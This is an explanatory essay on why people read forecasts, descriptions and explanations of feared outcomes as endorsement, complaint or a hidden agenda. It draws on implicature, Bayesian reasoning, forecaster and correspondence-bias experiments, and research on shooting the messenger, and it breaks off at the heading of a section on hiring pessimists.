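# Why neutral analysis of bad outcomes is read as endorsement, complaint or a hidden agenda

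## Describing, predicting, explaining and approving

When people describe, predict or explain an outcome that everyone fears, some of their audience often concludes that they want it, are airing a grievance, or are serving an interest they haven't disclosed. Strategists who wrote about nuclear war met this reaction, as have epidemiologists, climate scientists and, more recently, people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence. Psychologists, economists and philosophers of language have each studied part of the problem, mostly without a shared vocabulary, so the terms need to be defined first.

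When a doctor tells a patient that a tumour will probably spread, the patient may be angry or ask for a second opinion, but does not suppose that the doctor hopes it will. When a military analyst says on television that their own country will probably lose the war it is fighting, many viewers will suppose that the analyst hopes for defeat, or suspect that the analyst has turned against the country or is being paid by someone. Yet in both cases the speaker says only that a bad outcome is probable, not whether they would welcome it.

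Patients do judge doctors a little more harshly after bad news. Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of “bad news” and “neutral/good news” on patients' perception*, asked 186 cancer outpatients in Sweden to score their doctor's empathy out of 50. The median was 44 after bad news and 48 after neutral or good news, a small effect that rests on only 31 bad-news consultations. *Communication of Bad News to Patients* describes a 2015 randomised trial in which 100 patients watched actors play a doctor giving a more or a less optimistic message. On a scale from 0 (most compassionate) to 50 (least), the more optimistic doctor scored 15 and the less optimistic one 23. Both questionnaires concern the doctor's manner, though, and a patient can find a doctor cold without thinking that the doctor welcomes the illness.

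Nearly everybody wants tumours not to spread, while a war usually has domestic opponents and people who sympathise with the enemy, so a forecast of defeat looks like a clue to the analyst's own position. Stavrova (2019), in *Social Perception of Forecasters*, found that people read wishes into forecasts most readily when the outcome divides opinion. Another difference is that the patient came to the doctor for a prognosis, so nobody has to wonder why the doctor gave one.

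### Five acts

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish five things a person can do with an outcome. Here is an example of each, using defeat in a war.

| Act | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the outcome | "If we lose the war, we lose the port and the eastern provinces." | Whether defeat is likely |
| Giving its probability | "We will probably lose the war." | Why |
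| Explaining its causes | "If we lose the war, it will be because the enemy makes shells faster than we do." | Whether defeat would be good or bad |
| Approving of it | "It would be a good thing if we lost the war." | What anyone should do |
| Recommending action | "We should ask for terms now, before we lose the war." | Whether the speaker is glad |

A person can do each of these without going on to the next. Defence planners describe the loss of a port in great detail while thinking it very unlikely. A bookmaker can offer odds on a war with no idea what will decide it. Historians explain defeats they deplore. An exile may hope that the regime at home loses without advising any soldier to desert. A person can also recommend an outcome without wanting it, as when a general who hates the prospect of surrender recommends it because the alternatives seem worse.

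Writers on AI sometimes mark these boundaries themselves. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project about how companies might reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. A plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July 2026 is openly a recommendation: "We recommend an international deal between all major world powers." It calls for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown.

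Neutral analysis, then, is an account of what may happen, how it could happen and how likely it is, without any claim about whether it would be good or what should be done. It covers only the first three rows of the table. Philosophers dispute whether any description of a catastrophe can be wholly free of values, but this definition requires only that the speaker make neither of those two claims.

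### Implicature

People can hear a claim that a speaker never made. The standard account of why comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) imagined two people talking about a friend who now works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker never says the friend is dishonest, but the listener infers it by asking why anyone would mention prison.

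Implicature is what a listener infers from the fact that someone said something, beyond its literal content. In Grice's account, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they expect him to give about as much information as the conversation needs and to be truthful, relevant and clear. When a remark seems to fall short, they look for a belief he could hold that would make the remark cooperative. The listener reasons roughly as follows: he has said *p*; I have no reason to think he has stopped cooperating; he could not be cooperating unless he thought *q*; he knows that I can see this, and he has done nothing to stop me thinking *q*; so he means me to think *q*, or is at least willing to let me.

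In the analyst's case, *p* is his forecast. The viewers know that the war is going badly, that morale matters, and that he could have talked about something else. They infer that he would not be saying this now unless he thought something more. He may think that the country should make peace, that the government has been lying about the front, that defeat would serve the country right, or only that people should get ready. Grice held that when several explanations would fit and the list is open, what the speaker has implied is indeterminate to the same degree. A viewer who settles on one explanation concludes more than the reasoning supports.

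Grice's notion of implying something is narrower than the everyday one, because it requires the speaker to expect that the listener can work out the extra message. An analyst who never thought of that message has implied nothing in this sense, and the viewer has treated the remark as an unintended sign, as a cough is a sign of illness. A viewer at home can't easily tell whether the analyst was hinting at something.

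Drier phrasing often doesn't help. Grice attributed the inference to the act of saying something, so unless the wording contributes to it, rephrasing the same content will produce the same inference. A speaker can cancel the inference by adding a clause, as *AI 2027* does in a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" But Grice observed that a person who volunteers more assurance than anyone asked for may raise the doubt they meant to settle, and an unrequested denial can easily have the same effect.

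A speaker's choice of wording gives the listener a further clue. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, discuss a treatment that 85% of patients survive, which is the same treatment as one that kills 15%. Speakers do not choose between such descriptions at random. In an earlier experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants read about a research team and then described its record to a manager. Those who had read about an impressive team were more likely to report the number of successes than those who had read about a poor one. Somebody who hears only about the failures has therefore learned a little about what the speaker thinks of the team. McKenzie and colleagues call this kind of clue an implicit recommendation. They conclude that a listener who responds to it need not be making an error, whereas for decades most researchers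 on decision-making held that a rational person must respond identically to equivalent descriptions.

In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences can produce the effect by themselves. Students rated a basketball player at 4.93 out of 10 when they read that he made 40% of his shots, and at 3.42 when they read that he missed 60%. Another group saw one of the two wordings and only guessed how often a typical player makes his shots. Their guesses averaged about 42% after the "made" wording and 49% after the "missed" wording. The researchers then passed each guess to a new participant, who saw the player's record worded both ways at once. These participants still rated the player higher if their guess came from someone who had read "made" (5.50 against 4.46), even though they had not seen a one-sided description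 themselves. In a second experiment, the effect was weaker among people who already knew a lot about basketball and so had less need to infer from the wording what was typical.

These experiments concern basketball players and research teams, and the speaker's wording reveals only a comparison with the average or a mildly good opinion. Either is very different from a wish for national defeat. Still, the experiments suggest that not every listener who infers more than the literal words is simply irrational.

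### Three readings

In the endorsement reading, the audience assumes that someone who describes or predicts an outcome wants it or approves of it. For example, a legal expert says he expects a surveillance law to pass, and the audience concludes that he supports it.

In the complaint reading, people take a description of a risk as a sign of grievance or disloyalty. For example, a nurse tells a staff meeting that the ward will run out of beds by January. The manager takes her forecast as a criticism of him and replies that anyone unhappy with how the hospital is run is free to work elsewhere.

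People who suspect a hidden agenda think the speaker is describing a risk to serve an unstated interest. For example, when an engineer warns that a flood wall will fail within ten years, the town council suspects her of seeking work for her firm, which builds flood walls.

These suspicions call for different answers. If viewers think the analyst wants his country to lose, it is relevant that his daughter is serving at the front. Similar evidence about the engineer's wishes doesn't help her. The council may accept that she dreads a flood and still think she shaded the estimate, because her firm profits if people believe her, whether or not the flood comes. In the exchange over *AI 2027*, one commenter cited the footnote and added that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. The reply was that leaving a company shows some disagreement with it, but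 someone who leaves may still work from its assumptions. The footnote was a disclaimer about hopes, so it could not settle a doubt about where the premises came from.

### Two neighbouring ideas

Social psychologists have studied a related complaint, the hostile media effect, in which partisans see balanced coverage as biased against their own side. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Arab students gave it 6.7 on average and pro-Israeli students 2.9. The groups also differed on what the coverage had contained, with pro-Israeli students estimating that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable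 and pro-Arab students estimating 26%.

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. Partisans who are sure that the facts favour their side will find even-handed coverage unfair, and they may also perceive or remember the content itself differently. Students with neutral or mixed views rated the clips at 3.8, so the coverage may not have been perfectly balanced, but an imbalance cannot explain why the two camps saw opposite slants.

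The effect requires partisans and concerns how fair they think an account is. A single forecast can be read as endorsement when a listener wonders about the person who made it, even if the listener isn't partisan and there is no second side. The two can occur together. The Stanford students also judged the editors' personal views, and again each camp placed the editors closer to its opponents than those opponents did.

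The other related concept is the information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He adds that drawing attention to a potent idea can be dangerous even when the idea is already public, because an adversary has countless options to search through and public discussion of weak points narrows the search. Someone who objects to a lecture on these grounds may trust the lecturer completely, because the objection is that accurate information could reach a person who would use it to cause harm.

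Bostrom's category of "signalling hazard" is close to the three readings. It covers the risk that comes from what a statement, and the fact of making it, reveal about the sender. He gives the example of a serious academic who avoids a topic because it attracts crackpots. The academic loses something by avoiding it, and society does too if the most capable people stay away from the subject.

### Error or sound inference

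All three readings are sometimes mistakes, but not always. People's hopes do colour their forecasts, if only modestly (the average correlation in one of Stavrova's samples was .29), and some people who warn of dangers profit from the warning. The question is when these readings are errors and when they are sound inferences from thin evidence.

Probability theory gives the question a definite shape. Write *W* for "the speaker wants the outcome" and *F* for "the speaker forecasts it". Then

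P(*W* | *F*) / P(not *W* | *F*) = [P(*W*) / P(not *W*)] × [P(*F* | *W*) / P(*F* | not *W*)]

A forecast should multiply a listener's odds that the speaker wants the outcome by how much likelier people who want it are to make that forecast than people who don't. Suppose that 5% of commentators secretly hope for defeat, and that 60% of those predict it, compared with 30% of the others. A commentator who hopes for defeat is then twice as likely to predict it, so hearing the prediction should raise the listener's estimate that this commentator does from 5% to a little under 10%. The listener is right to be more suspicious, but anyone who concludes that the commentator wants to lose will be wrong about nine times in ten. For the doctor, the starting probability is so close to zero that doubling it makes no practical difference.

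The numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones in real disputes, which is a large part of why the disputes last. The same arithmetic applies to concealed interests, though the multiplier there may vary a lot. Bizzotto models a forecaster who favours one option in a referendum and must weigh the chance of swaying the vote against a reputation for honesty. The model predicts that the forecaster becomes more likely to lie as the forecast gains influence over voters, and data from the Brexit referendum support this. If that holds more widely, listeners have the most reason to be wary of a forecast when a great deal depends on whether they believe it.

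## Why listeners take a forecast for a wish

Listeners do adjust their judgements in the direction that probability theory calls for, and Stavrova measured by how much in three experiments. The first took place before a Dutch referendum in March 2018 on a law that would let the security services monitor people's online behaviour more closely. Stavrova gave 296 first-year psychology students a short text about Paul van den Bos, a legal expert and political forecaster. Half read that he expected most voters to reject the law, so that it would not take effect, and the other half read that he expected it to survive the vote. The students then rated, on scales from 1 to 9, whether he supported the law, whether he wanted it to take effect and how he would vote.

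The forecaster who expected the law to take effect scored 5.76 on average, and the one who expected it to fail scored 3.64. Psychologists usually express such a gap as *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their average). By convention a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and this one was 1.30. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random student who rated the first forecaster would give a higher score than a random student who rated the second about 82 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The students also placed the first forecaster further to the right politically (5.39 against 4.57, *d* = 0.46), although they knew only how he expected other people to vote.

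A *d* of 1.30 is very large for social psychology, but it measures the difference between the two groups, not how sure either group was. The midpoint of the scale is 5, so the students saw the first forecaster as a lukewarm supporter at most and the second as a moderate opponent. No group read about an expert who made no forecast, so the effect of each prediction alone on the students' opinions is unknown.

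For the second experiment, Stavrova recruited 198 Americans online and showed them one-line forecasts by 28 invented people. For example, Jessica thinks (or does not think) that it will rain tomorrow, and James thinks (or does not think) that scientists will soon find a cure for cancer. Participants rated how much each person wanted the event to happen. The average rating was 4.92 for people who predicted the event and 3.99 for people who did not (*d* = 0.52). For individual forecasts, *d* ranged from -0.24 to 1.36. A negative value means that participants thought the person who predicted the event wanted it less, but -0.24 was not distinguishable from zero. In a plain-language summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Stavrova mentions that someone who forecast a snowy winter seemed to want more snow than someone who did not.

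Both of these experiments left participants to guess what the forecaster wanted. In the third, Stavrova told her 192 participants that Jack supported a party in a small European country and approved of its programme. In one version, he thought the party's chances in the next election were very good; in the other, he thought they were very slim. Participants rated his desire for victory at 7.99 out of 9 when he was optimistic and 7.16 when he was pessimistic (*d* = 0.60). They also thought that the pessimistic Jack identified less with his party (*d* = 0.49) and was less likely to vote for it (*d* = 0.55).

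Participants doubted the pessimistic Jack's loyalty a little, but they still believed he wanted his party to win. Their lower estimate of how likely he was to vote is also partly reasonable, because a supporter who thinks the election is lost may well stay at home. Some of the drop may also reflect a general preference for optimistic forecasters, which people could have without any belief about what a pessimist wants. Still, even a small doubt about loyalty can matter in real politics. Stavrova suggests that a party might replace an adviser who forecasts defeat, and that advisers who foresee this may keep such forecasts to themselves.

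### Outcomes that nearly everyone dreads

Stavrova expected people to infer wishes more readily from some of the 28 forecasts than from others, and she tested two possible reasons. One was how far people agree on whether the outcome is good. As she predicted, participants readily inferred wishes from forecasts about outcomes that divide people, such as elections, sporting contests and new products, but hardly at all when most people share a view of the outcome, as with a rise in income inequality or the end of international terrorism.

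Stavrova fitted a curve to the 28 outcomes, and it shows the inference weakening towards both ends, but faster towards the undesirable one. By her reported coefficients, the inference reaches zero about two and a half points below the average outcome on a nine-point scale of desirability. The pattern remained when she reran the analysis with a statistical method designed for ratings so close to the bottom of the scale that they have no room to differ, as the ratings for dreaded outcomes might have been. It also remained when she separately allowed for how much the ratings of each outcome varied.

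Almost everyone dreads human extinction. If the pattern extends that far, few listeners would probably conclude that someone who forecasts extinction is hoping for it, though they may still hear a complaint or suspect a hidden agenda. Listeners would probably mistake a forecast for endorsement much more often when some people look forward to the predicted future and others hate it, such as one in which machines do most paid work. Disputes over AI involve many forecasts of that kind. This extrapolation goes some way beyond the data, since a rise in income inequality is much milder than extinction and has more defenders.

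Stavrova also tested whether listeners have learned where wishes and forecasts go together in practice. She asked participants how likely they thought each of the 28 events was and how much they wanted it. The two answers were closely related for some events (the highest correlation was .72) and unrelated or even slightly opposed for others (-.17). The stronger this link was for an event, the more strongly participants inferred other people's wishes from their forecasts (a correlation of .80 across the 28 events). But because the same people supplied both sets of answers, they may have assumed that others think as they do, rather than learned where the link holds.

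### How far a forecast should move a listener

How much suspicion a forecast justifies depends heavily on how many people want the outcome in the first place. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 commentators want a certain outcome, and that 60% of those predict it, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 12 of the 20 who want it predict it, and so do 24 of the other 80. Anyone who hears the prediction is listening to one of 36 people, 12 of whom want the outcome:

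P(*W* | *F*) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%

The prediction should raise the listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker wants the outcome from 20% to 33%, which means two out of three people who make the prediction still don't want the outcome.

Now suppose that only 1% of commentators want the outcome, with everything else the same:

P(*W* | *F*) = (0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) = 0.006 / 0.303 ≈ 2%

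When someone predicts an event that everyone dreads, the prediction still doubles the odds that they want it but, as with the doctor's prognosis, that makes almost no difference. A listener who concludes that the speaker wants the event is making a much worse mistake than one who concludes the same from an election forecast.

The example also shows how careful listeners would respond in Stavrova's experiments, which compared people who predict an outcome with people who don't. In the 20% case, 8 of the 64 commentators who don't predict the outcome want it. A careful listener would therefore put the chance of a wish at 33% for someone who predicts the outcome and 12.5% for someone who doesn't. In the 1% case the figures are about 2% and 0.6%, a difference too small to see on a nine-point scale. So careful listeners would show a large gap for contested outcomes and almost none for dreaded ones.

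It is harder to say whether the gaps participants inferred were too large. Their own wishes and forecasts had an average correlation of .29, which implies that people who expect an outcome want it more than people who don't by a *d* of a little under 0.5. Participants inferred a *d* of 0.52. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is relative to the spread of real wishes and the second to the spread of participants' guesses, but they give no sign that participants overestimated the gaps on average.

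In some cases, listeners seem to read too much desire into a forecast. Participants who more strongly wanted a rise in income inequality or the end of terrorism thought it less likely, perhaps to brace themselves for disappointment. A listener who knew this would treat a gloomy forecast on such a subject as weak evidence that the speaker cares. Participants never reliably made that inference about other people, and at best they inferred nothing from the forecast.

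Listeners who know that Jack supports his party should be nearly certain that he wants it to win. If they start out 98% sure, and people who want the party to lose are twice as likely to forecast its defeat as people who want it to win, Jack's pessimism should lower their estimate to 96%. Ratings of how much someone wants something aren't probabilities, so the drop from 7.99 to 7.16 can't be converted directly, but it looks like a bigger change than a well-informed listener would make.

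Jack's pessimism also has ordinary explanations. According to Stavrova, people may predict what they don't want because they are afraid of jinxing the result, want to alarm others into preventing it, or are just trying to be accurate. She cites Doug Sosnik, a prominent Democrat who argued in the *Washington Post* in 2017 that Donald Trump was on track for re-election. Few readers who knew Sosnik's career can have thought he wanted Trump to win, but other readers would have had much less evidence of what he wanted.

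### How much wishes colour real forecasts

How strongly a forecast suggests a wish depends on how much more likely people are to predict an outcome when they want it. Psychologists call this tendency desirability bias, or wishful thinking. Stavrova traces the finding to the American presidential election of 1932, when most supporters of Franklin Roosevelt and most supporters of Herbert Hoover expected their own candidate to win.

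Surveys of this kind can't show that the wish causes the forecast. For instance, people who love a team also know more about it and may have better reasons for their optimism. Researchers have therefore tried to create wishes in the laboratory, and Windschitl, Miller and colleagues review the results in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. In the most common design, participants predict whether the next card from a deck will be marked. They know what share of the cards are marked, and some of them will win money if a marked card comes up. When half the deck is marked, the prospect of money strongly affects people's predictions.

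The effect is much weaker when the answer is a fact that people could work out. In an earlier study, Windschitl and other colleagues asked trivia questions, such as whether a whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and paid participants if one particular answer was correct. Overall, the money did not significantly change their answers. It did so only on questions so hard that people had no idea which answer was right. Windschitl and colleagues explain this as biased guessing, meaning that people often weigh the evidence fairly but pick the outcome they want when a prediction feels like a guess.

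Windschitl and colleagues then tested this account on events that mix skill and luck. In the first of six new studies, 53 students at the University of Iowa predicted the winners of toy car races down a sloping board. The researchers had made each student favour either a blue or a yellow team. Some pairs of cars looked evenly matched, while in others one car looked clearly faster. The students' predictions were biased towards their own team, and more so when the cars looked evenly matched. The researchers had also expected more wishful thinking when bumps and posts on the board made the race more random, but found no consistent sign of it across the six studies.

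The multiplier in the worked example therefore depends on the evidence. When the evidence is evenly balanced, people's wishes can tip their predictions, so a prediction is some evidence of what the person wants. When the evidence points strongly one way, hopeful and fearful people will mostly predict the same thing. Suppose that 90% of those who want an outcome predict it and so do 85% of those who don't. A listener who saw a 20% chance that the speaker wanted the outcome should then raise it only to 21%. So a viewer who accuses an analyst of wanting defeat may be disagreeing with the analyst about the evidence. If the viewer thinks the war could go either way, the forecast looks like a choice, even though the analyst thinks the evidence allows no other forecast.

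Windschitl and colleagues note that the evidence on whether wishes affect the probabilities people state is mixed, and that recent work finds wishes affect flat predictions more. A listener should therefore be able to infer more about a speaker's wishes from "We will lose" than from "there is a 70% chance that we lose", even if both speakers have seen the same reports from the front.

### Opinions that somebody else chose

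People who make forecasts often had little choice about making them. A ministry may ask an official to describe the worst case, or an editor may commission an article on how a war could be lost. If everyone who accepted the job would have written much the same thing, readers should learn nothing about the writer's wishes from it, and the multiplier in the formula is 1. Social psychologists have tested whether listeners make this allowance in one of the field's best-known series of experiments.

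Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 Duke University students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and said that a student at a nearby university had written it for a political science exam. The essay was deliberately mediocre (C+ work, in their estimate) and either defended or criticised Castro. Participants also saw the exam question, which either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. They then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable).

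When the writer had a choice, participants put the defender of Castro at 59.6 and the critic at 17.4. When the exam question dictated the side, they still put the defender at 44.1 and the critic at 22.9. Participants allowed for the instruction, but the gap shrank only by about half, when it should have disappeared if the essays revealed nothing about their writers' views. Estimates varied far more among those who read the compulsory defence of Castro than in any other group, because some of them almost ignored the essay and others took it nearly at face value.

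Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute what people say or do to their attitudes even when the situation explains it. Gilbert and Malone wrote in 1995 that people draw such conclusions "even when a logical analysis suggests they should not."

Jones and Harris tested other explanations for this result. One was that participants hadn't noticed the instruction or had found it implausible, so a second experiment presented the essay as a debater's opening statement and asked participants how free the writer had been. They recognised that he had very little choice, but still took much of what he wrote as his own opinion. Making some of them write an essay to order first did not reduce this tendency. Another explanation was that participants thought nobody could produce such arguments without half believing them. To test this, a third experiment used a recording about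 racial segregation in which the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments before he began. The gap between the views participants attributed to speakers on the two sides shrank when the speaker had no choice, but it remained large.

The participants can still be defended, because even a writer who is assigned a side chooses how to argue for it, and a believer might argue with more conviction. Jones and Harris accepted this. They expected the effect to vanish if somebody merely read out a prepared text under strong pressure, and they concluded only that people treat assigned arguments as more informative than a rational analysis would. Requiring a numerical answer may also exaggerate the effect, since participants with no idea what the writer thinks can base their answer only on the essay.

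In the second experiment, some participants read an essay that balanced arguments for and against Castro, then rated how pro-Castro its writer was. When the writer had been free to choose his position, they rated him at 42.9, well above their own average of about 32. When the debate captain had told him to attack Castro and he wrote a balanced essay instead, they rated him at about 40, roughly the same as writers who had defended Castro on instruction. When the captain had told him to defend Castro, the same essay earned him a 33. To an audience mostly hostile to Castro, a balanced essay by someone who could have attacked him looked like sympathy. These figures are only suggestive, because the groups were small (seven to nine people each) and the scale had no true neutral point.

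### How the essay experiments have held up

Correspondence bias has held up well when other researchers repeated the work, while many famous findings in social psychology have shrunk or disappeared. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 findings with samples from many countries. It tested correspondence bias with a later version of the experiment, in which participants read an essay on capital punishment and then learned that the writer had been assigned his position. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour), the 7,197 participants placed the writer at 10.98 if the essay supported capital punishment and at 4.45 if it opposed it. After adjusting for how constrained participants thought the writer was, the difference was a *d* of 1.82. Several other findings in the same project had effects of almost exactly zero.

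The effect was larger among participants who found the essay persuasive, which fits the idea that people treat a good argument as a sign of sincerity. An analyst who gives a vivid, well-argued account of how a disaster could happen may therefore attract more suspicion than one who gives a clumsy account.

Klein and colleagues told everyone that the position was assigned, so their result can't show how much people discount an opinion when they know it was assigned, but two smaller studies can. *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire* describes an experiment on affirmative action in which the gap between the two sides had a *d* of 2.0 when the writer chose freely and 0.84 when he did not. Nalipay (2017), in *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes*, repeated the first Jones and Harris experiment with 145 college students in the Philippines, four months after the country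 passed a disputed law on reproductive health. She used the same range of scores, so the sizes of the gaps can be compared directly.

| Experiment | Subject | Gap when the writer chose | Gap when the side was assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Harris, first | Castro's Cuba | 42 | 21 |
| Jones and Harris, second | Castro's Cuba | 35 | 18 |
| Nalipay | Reproductive health law | 21 | 21 |

Nalipay's students did not allow for the assignment at all, even though their answers to a later question showed they had understood it. It is unclear why they differed from the Americans. The gap for writers who chose freely was also much smaller in her study, so the students may have found both essays less revealing to begin with.

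Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) list several candidates. People may start from the behaviour itself and adjust too little for the situation. Relatedly, they may form an impression of the person automatically and often not make the effort to correct it. Observers may also not know what pressures the person was under, or may underestimate how strongly such pressures affect people. If effort is the obstacle, a reader who skims a headline should make less allowance than one who reads the whole article. Telling the audience who commissioned a forecast, and why, ought to help more if the problem is that they don't know the circumstances.

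The two lines of research are not perfectly comparable, because an essay that defends Castro is advocacy, whereas a forecast need not favour anything. Stavrova's forecasters also had no stated reason for speaking. But she drew on the essay experiments in designing her own, and together they suggest that audiences often fail to allow fully for the circumstances of a forecast. If an official describes the worst case because a minister asked for it, some listeners who know this can still be expected to wonder whether the official wants it to happen.

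### Explaining and excusing

Explanation raises a similar suspicion. People who study massacres, torture and other cruelty have long worried that explaining why someone did a terrible thing will sound like excusing it, or will gradually become an excuse.

Some explanations are more likely than others to be mistaken for endorsement. Suppose a historian is explaining why a soldier shot prisoners. If she says he was a sadist, nobody will think she is on his side. If she says he was nineteen, that his officers had ordered it and that other men had been punished for refusing, some readers will think she is. The second answer may be more accurate, but it implies that many ordinary people would have done the same, which seems to leave less room for blame.

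Correspondence bias, the habit of explaining behaviour by character, makes the historian's position worse. Readers with this habit already believe the soldier shot because he was cruel, so her mention of his orders seems unnecessary to them. They look for her motive, and sympathy for the soldier is an obvious one. If they underestimate how much circumstances affect behaviour, even an accurate account of that effect will look to them like an excuse for him.

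Listeners who fear that explaining wrongdoing will soften attitudes to the wrongdoer may be right. *Self-serving beliefs about science* reviews research in which mechanistic scientific explanations of behaviour weakened people's belief in free will, and with it their tendency to blame others and their wish to see them punished. The explainer's own attitude may soften too, since the explainer has spent longer with the explanation than anyone else.

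However, blaming someone less is far from approving of what they did. A reader can decide that the soldier deserves ten years in prison instead of twenty without thinking any better of the shooting. Explanations also don't always soften readers. Andreychik (2009), in *Ingroup Identity Moderates the Impact of Social Explanations on Intergroup Attitudes*, concluded that explanations that point to external causes do not necessarily make people kinder to another group, and that the effect depends on how people identify with their own group. The same account of an enemy's motives could therefore soften one reader and leave another unmoved or angrier.

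Most explanations of future disasters concern circumstances, because nobody has yet done anything to be blamed for. An analyst who expects defeat will talk about shell production, conscription and the enemy's reasons for fighting on. The enemy's reasons are the riskiest of these to discuss. To predict what the enemy will do, she has to describe the war as the enemy sees it, which may include grievances the enemy considers just. Leaving them out makes her forecast worse, but if she includes them, part of her audience will think she shares them.

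## Why bad news and pessimistic forecasts are resisted

People can also resist bad news without forming any view about what the speaker wants. Suppose a hydrologist tells a farmer that her well will run dry within two years. She may take a dislike to him but start drilling a deeper well anyway. She may like him but think his calculations are wrong. Or she may leave his report unopened for a month. People tend to call all these reactions "shooting the messenger", but disliking the person who brings bad news is different from disbelieving the news or avoiding it.

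The evidence is strongest for the dislike, which psychologists have produced repeatedly in controlled experiments. They still disagree about whether people give bad news too little weight when they revise their beliefs. People avoid some kinds of bad news and seek out others. Most of this research is about private losses, often tiny ones such as missing a two-dollar prize, so applying it to wars or pandemics requires further argument.

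### Disliking the messenger

The messenger effect is the tendency to dislike a person who delivers bad news but did not cause it. Researchers already knew that people think poorly of those who criticise them, but that reaction could be reasonable, since a critic may be unfair. In *Shooting the Messenger*, John, Blunden and Liu (2019) ran eleven experiments with messengers who plainly had no say in the news they delivered.

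*"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants could win an extra $2 depending on whether a number drawn from a hat was odd or even. One research assistant drew the number and handed it to a colleague, who read it out. Losers rated this colleague as less likeable than winners did, although she had no part in drawing the number. Because the comparison is between losers and winners, some of the gap may come from winners liking her more for bringing good news.

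John and colleagues tested whether bad news makes people dislike the person who delivers it, or just puts them in a bad mood that makes them dislike everyone in the room. They asked participants to imagine a hospital appointment at which they learned whether a skin biopsy had found cancer. One nurse gave them the result and another was there to schedule a follow-up. When the news was bad, participants liked the first nurse less, but they liked the second no less.

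That result is also hard to reconcile with an older theory of the messenger effect. *Examining the trade-off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts* (Stavrova and Evans, 2019) describes the idea that, by association, unpleasant information "contaminates" whoever transmits it. If association were enough, some of the unpleasantness should have attached to the second nurse, who was also present. The theory could still hold if the association forms mainly with the person who delivers the news.

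John and colleagues also found that the effect is distinct from the reaction to information that people disagree with. Disagreement also affects how people judge a speaker. Stavrova and Evans cite a 1974 experiment in which researchers picked people at random to summarise a political speech, and listeners who agreed with the speech thought better of the summarisers. An analyst who predicts defeat on television may therefore be disliked both for bringing bad news and for contradicting viewers who expect to win.

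### Looking for someone behind a chance event

John and colleagues attribute part of the dislike of the messenger to what they call sense-making. When something bad happens to people, they want to know why it happened to them. A number drawn from a hat doesn't explain that, so they look for a person whose intentions could explain the result, and the messenger is the nearest one.

Several of the experiments test steps in this account. Receiving bad news increased participants' desire to make sense of events. When the researchers stimulated that desire, participants disliked bearers of bad news more. Participants were also harsher when the news was unexpected, which the account implies because unexpected news needs more explaining.

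In one scenario, participants imagined an airport employee announcing that their flight would leave three hours late. Half read that flights would still depart in the scheduled order, and half read that another plane had taken their slot. The second group rated the employee particularly low, even though the delay was the same. One possible reason is that they were trying to make sense of the bad news. Another is that passengers who lose their place in a queue have a fair complaint against somebody, and the employee may seem to represent whoever made the decision.

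In the account's last step, people attribute bad motives to the messenger. In another experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. A research assistant told them the result. Those who had guessed wrong liked her less and thought she had hoped they would get it wrong. Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News* describes a lottery version in which losers were more likely to say the person drawing the number had tried to draw a losing one.

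Warren points out that the assistant in the headline experiment had no control over the result. She could still have hoped for a particular result, but she would have reported a wrong guess whether she was pleased or sorry, so losers had no more reason to suspect her than winners did.

A link between suspicion and dislike doesn't show which comes first, since people may dislike the messenger and then look for a reason. John and colleagues therefore varied the messenger's motives separately from the news, and found that participants who knew the messenger meant well disliked her less after bad news. According to Everyday Psych, one way they did this was to let the messenger, who drew the number, win money if the participant won. Messengers who apologised or expressed sympathy still got poor ratings.

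An apology doesn't show what the messenger had hoped for, whereas a messenger who loses money when the participant loses has an obvious reason to want the participant to win. Still, stating one's intentions can sometimes help. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* reports that people found criticism of their morals less unfair when the sender stated an intention to help than when the sender stated none. Whether the sender belonged to their own group made little difference. This finding may not extend to how much people like someone who reads out a lottery number, because fairness isn't the same as likeability and a critic chooses what to say.

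Most of the experiments measured how likeable the messenger seemed, but one found that participants also judged bearers of bad news to be less competent. If that happens outside the laboratory, people might disbelieve the messenger as well as dislike them, because they have less reason to accept a warning from someone they think incompetent. John and colleagues worry particularly about medicine, where the person who delivers the diagnosis often also provides the treatment.

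### Hiring a pessimist

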